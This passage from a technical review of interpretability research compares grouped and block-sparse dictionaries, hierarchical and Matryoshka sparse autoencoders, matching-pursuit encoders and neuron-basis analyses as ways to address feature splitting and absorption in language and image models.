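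Edits to the model support this. Dalili and Mahdavi used prompts that name a month and then repeat the sentence up to the month. Removing the eight dimensions of the main month group from the activation lowered the total probability of month names from 86% to 41%. Removing the dimensions of the next-best month group left it at 86%.

The dictionaries were more closely matched on GPT-2 small, where each had 24,576 directions and about 120 active per token. SASA's directions were divided into 4,096 groups of six. Absorption here is the average share of a concept's component that comes from units other than the concept's main ones. The ten families are sets of words such as weekdays, colours and countries.

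| Dictionary | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Prediction quality kept | Accuracy of written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 52.7% | 99.6% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 55.2% | 99.7% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 46.4% | 99.6% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 11.3% | 23.9% | 98.7% | 83.2% |

Replacing the model's activation with SASA's reconstruction lowers the quality of its next-token predictions by 1.3%, about three times the loss with the other methods. SASA's groups are also slightly harder to describe in words, perhaps because one description has to cover several related values.

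The family scores favour SASA because they count a whole group as one unit, with six directions to hold parts of a concept, while an SAE latent has only one. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups to two directions, family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka score, so most of the advantage depends on the size of the unit. The first-letter test is fairer because it scores each direction separately, and groups of two still did well on it, at 13.9%. But SASA's advantage over TopK on this test depended on dictionary width. TopK had slightly less absorption when the dictionaries had half or twice as many directions.

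Comparing the methods with the same number of directions gives clearer evidence. Dalili and Mahdavi chose units that detect a family and trained a classifier to identify which member the text mentioned from how strongly those units activated. With six directions, the classifier reached 86.2% using SASA and 68.9% using the best ordinary SAE. With 24 directions, the figures were 94.8% and 86.7%. The ordinary SAE thus contains much of the same information but spreads it over more latents, which is consistent with the dilution Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

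SASA reduces some splitting, but its groups can also be too broad and merge separate features. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions of its six-dimensional space. A token names a weekday or a month but not both, so this group is probably a mixture, as Engels and colleagues define it, rather than one irreducible feature.

### Blocks in image models

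The interpretability company Goodfire developed nearly the same design for image models. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls it a block-sparse featurizer and tests three versions. The first keeps only the k longest blocks. The second does too, but it uses perpendicular directions within each block and the same directions for encoding and decoding. The third shortens every block by a fixed amount, which removes the shortest ones.

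On artificial sums of lines and curves, the best block for each feature explained 93–97% of that feature's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Fel, Kowal and Byun note in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that the SAE could combine as many of its best latents as a block has directions, so the two were compared at equal size, unlike in the count of months.

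The data still follow the design's assumption that an activation is a sum of points from a few small subspaces. This match strongly affects the results. MFA, a related method from work on language models, assumes that each activation comes from a single region, and it explained only 38% on the same data. When Fel and colleagues changed it to add up the contributions of several regions, it explained 88%.

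The true structure of real activations is unknown, so the researchers compared how many bits each dictionary needs to describe an activation to a chosen accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits when listing which ones are active. For example, if 48 of a dictionary's 12,288 directions are active, identifying them separately takes about 449 bits, but identifying 16 blocks of three takes about 148. However, the block dictionary may need more bits for the strengths and the reconstruction error. On DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks still gave the shorter total description, and the best size was two to four directions. Blocks of one direction were also tested and could have given the shortest description, so this result is better evidence for multi-dimensional structure than the fact that the method returns blocks.

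The average block also used only about three dimensions when Fel and colleagues allowed it sixteen. They conclude that concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions. But a block can use three dimensions because it contains three unrelated one-dimensional features. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports this on artificial data, and the rank penalty in SASA doesn't fully prevent it. In another synthetic test by Dalili and Mahdavi, groups matched to one-dimensional features still used about four dimensions with the penalty and seven without it.

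The clearest case of a block that unites split units comes from the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Each of these neurons responds to curves in a narrow range of angles, and SAE latents divide the full circle of angles more finely. A single block responds at every angle and represents the whole circle. The block gives a more compact description of what the neurons jointly represent, but the neurons already divide the circle to some extent. Fel and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the block as evidence that the many SAE latents are an artefact of the method and not a property of the network.

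### Blocks that split

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested whether blocks end splitting when the data suit them perfectly. They created 128 features, half straight and half curved, and summed four at a time. Their dictionary had 256 blocks of three directions each and allowed four active blocks. The best block explained 77% of a feature's variance on average. An ordinary SAE explained 36%, or 65% after its latents were grouped by when they fired. When the features tended to occur together, the grouped SAE fell to 59%, while the blocks stayed at 77%.

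Some features nevertheless split across two blocks, even when the dictionary had exactly as many blocks as there were features. Splitting increased when more blocks could be active, and with eight, every feature split. The two blocks sharing a feature held nearly perpendicular parts of its curve, so reconstructing the curve took both, whereas SAE latents cover different stretches of a curve.

Each feature ended up in a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so the outcome depended on the starting weights. This fits Tang and colleagues' argument that training can get stuck in a poor solution. Jerpelea and Ananthram recorded training and found that both blocks began to respond to the same feature early on, then moved apart as each learned what the other missed. They changed the selection rule so that two overlapping blocks could not fire together and one would eventually take over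 the feature. The share of features that the dictionary recovered well rose from 77% to 90%. Some splitting is therefore an accident of training, not a necessary result of the model's geometry or the choice of unit.

In two real image models, most features were still spread over several blocks, and Jerpelea and Ananthram had to switch off quite a few at once to see an effect.

### Dictionaries that keep the parent active

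Groups don't solve the problem of parents and children. A SASA group of width six has room for "animal" and five perpendicular refinements, so a small family fits in one group. But the parent and children then have no latents of their own, and the coordinates within the group are arbitrary. A family of a hundred animals needs at least twenty groups. If each group includes the "animal" direction, a text about dogs needs only one active group instead of two, so absorption occurs again, this time between groups.

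*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the tree into the dictionary. Each top-level latent has its own small SAE, which can run only when that latent is on. A "dog" latent below "animal" can't fire unless "animal" does. Leaving the parent off therefore no longer saves an active latent, and the child can represent just the refinement. Park, a coauthor, had worked on the WordNet study that suggested representing parents and refinements separately. On language model activations, the design improved both reconstruction and interpretability over a standard SAE, and needed less computation. The better reconstruction suggests that the tree fits the activations and isn't only a convenient way to label them.

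Matryoshka SAEs, by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, don't fix which latent belongs to which parent. They order the latents and train several nested dictionaries at once, so that the first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first m₂, and so on:

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + sparsity term

In the earlier example of "animal" and "dog", with a penalty weight of 0.1, merging the two lowered the loss on a dog text by about 0.06. If the smallest dictionary has the animal latent but no dog latent, keeping the animal latent off for dogs raises that dictionary's error from 1 to 2, which far outweighs the gain from merging. This protection works only between levels, because merging a parent and child that both belong to the smallest dictionary still lowers the loss.

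The nested dictionaries also tilt the parent latent towards its common refinements. If half of all animal texts are about dogs, the single direction that best reconstructs animal texts leans about 32° from "animal" towards the dog refinement. If a tenth are about dogs, it leans about 6°. The larger dictionaries push the latent back towards "animal", so it ends up between that direction and "animal" after training.

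Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and on a small model trained on children's stories. They found less absorption than in standard SAEs and better results when they used a few latents to detect or erase a concept, with slightly worse reconstruction. Dalili and Mahdavi's results on GPT-2 are much less favourable. Matryoshka SAEs had more first-letter absorption than TopK SAEs on average at every width and sparsity they tested. On concept families, absorption was lower in five of the ten settings and higher in the other five, including every setting with 240 active latents. One possible reason for the first-letter result is that first letters account for too little of the variance in GPT-2's middle layers to be included in the smallest dictionary. That would explain why nesting doesn't reduce first-letter absorption, but not why absorption increases.

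Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead. An ordinary encoder computes all strengths at once. Their matching-pursuit SAE picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and picks the next latent for what remains:

e ← e − (dᵢ · e) dᵢ

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "animal" and another for "dog", whose direction includes the animal direction. On a text about an unspecified animal, an ordinary encoder without thresholds would activate both, because the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Matching pursuit picks "animal" and subtracts it, which leaves nothing for the dog latent to match. Overlapping parent and child latents can thus coexist without the child activating when only the parent concept is present.

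Costa and colleagues found that their encoder recovered the structure of synthetic hierarchies, which standard SAEs could not capture faithfully. But the encoder can still favor a merged latent. If the activation is "animal" plus an equally strong dog refinement, the merged latent matches it best and explains it in one step. The encoder selects the parent first only if the animal component is more than about 2.4 times as strong as the refinement. Jerpelea and Ananthram likewise remark that greedy subtraction encourages a new kind of composition.

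None of these hierarchical designs is made for a ring. The design by Muchane and colleagues could place seven day latents below one weekday latent, which would group the days but lose their order. It would also need a component shared by all seven days, which the rings measured by Engels and colleagues have. A Matryoshka SAE might cover the ring with a few wide arcs in its smallest dictionary and narrower arcs in the larger ones. The result would look like a tree, with "early in the week" above Monday and Tuesday, even if the model represented the days only as a circle. Matching pursuit would still benefit from dividing the ring into narrower arcs, because its first step would leave a smaller error.

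### Neurons in place of dictionaries

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether interpretability needs learned dictionaries. They returned to neurons, the units in each layer's MLP. A neuron computes one number from the activation and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the model's running state. An SAE latent does something similar, but it isn't part of the model.

Researchers had turned to SAEs because neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, which they attributed to superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1. He found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret in a version with a modified architecture but the same size and training data. In Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons' positive or negative responses have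 one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. He attributes many apparent mixtures to neurons coming to detect more during training. One neuron, for example, first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested another Qwen model, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons give as sparse a basis as SAEs.

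In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what neurons add to the model's state as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In their samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Facts were spread over many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

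If neurons are the right units, there is no dictionary width to choose, because the model's architecture fixes the number of neurons. Feature splitting would then be a property of the SAE, the second network that researchers trained, and it would matter much less which width gives the true list of features.

Yet Cammarata's own results include something very like splitting. He trained the improved InceptionV1 at sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300. In small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. These networks were not trained to reconstruct activations with a sparse dictionary. Together with the curve detectors, this suggests that units of this kind divide categories and curves more finely whenever there are more of them, even without an SAE. The analogy is imperfect, because a larger network may also represent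 more information about cars, whereas a wider SAE describes the same model. The labels used to train InceptionV1 also distinguish several kinds of car, so training itself encourages the network to separate them.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, counted over all layers. In two other models with experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the sorting of tokens between experts, though inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. Individually readable neurons can therefore still add up to a very long description.

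The neuron studies also provide little evidence about the geometry of feature splitting. The rings of weekdays and months are in the model's residual stream, to which many neurons add their vectors. Neurons that each respond to one day could together produce a smooth ring or seven separate points, and labelling the neurons one by one would not distinguish these cases.

A readable neuron may also cover only part of its concept. The SAE latent that fired on words starting with S, but not on "short", was easy to describe and usually right when it fired. A neuron with the same gap could pass a test against random text. Researchers could look for absorption by repeating the spelling experiment by Chanin and colleagues on the model's own neurons. If they found such gaps, absorption would not be unique to sparse autoencoders.
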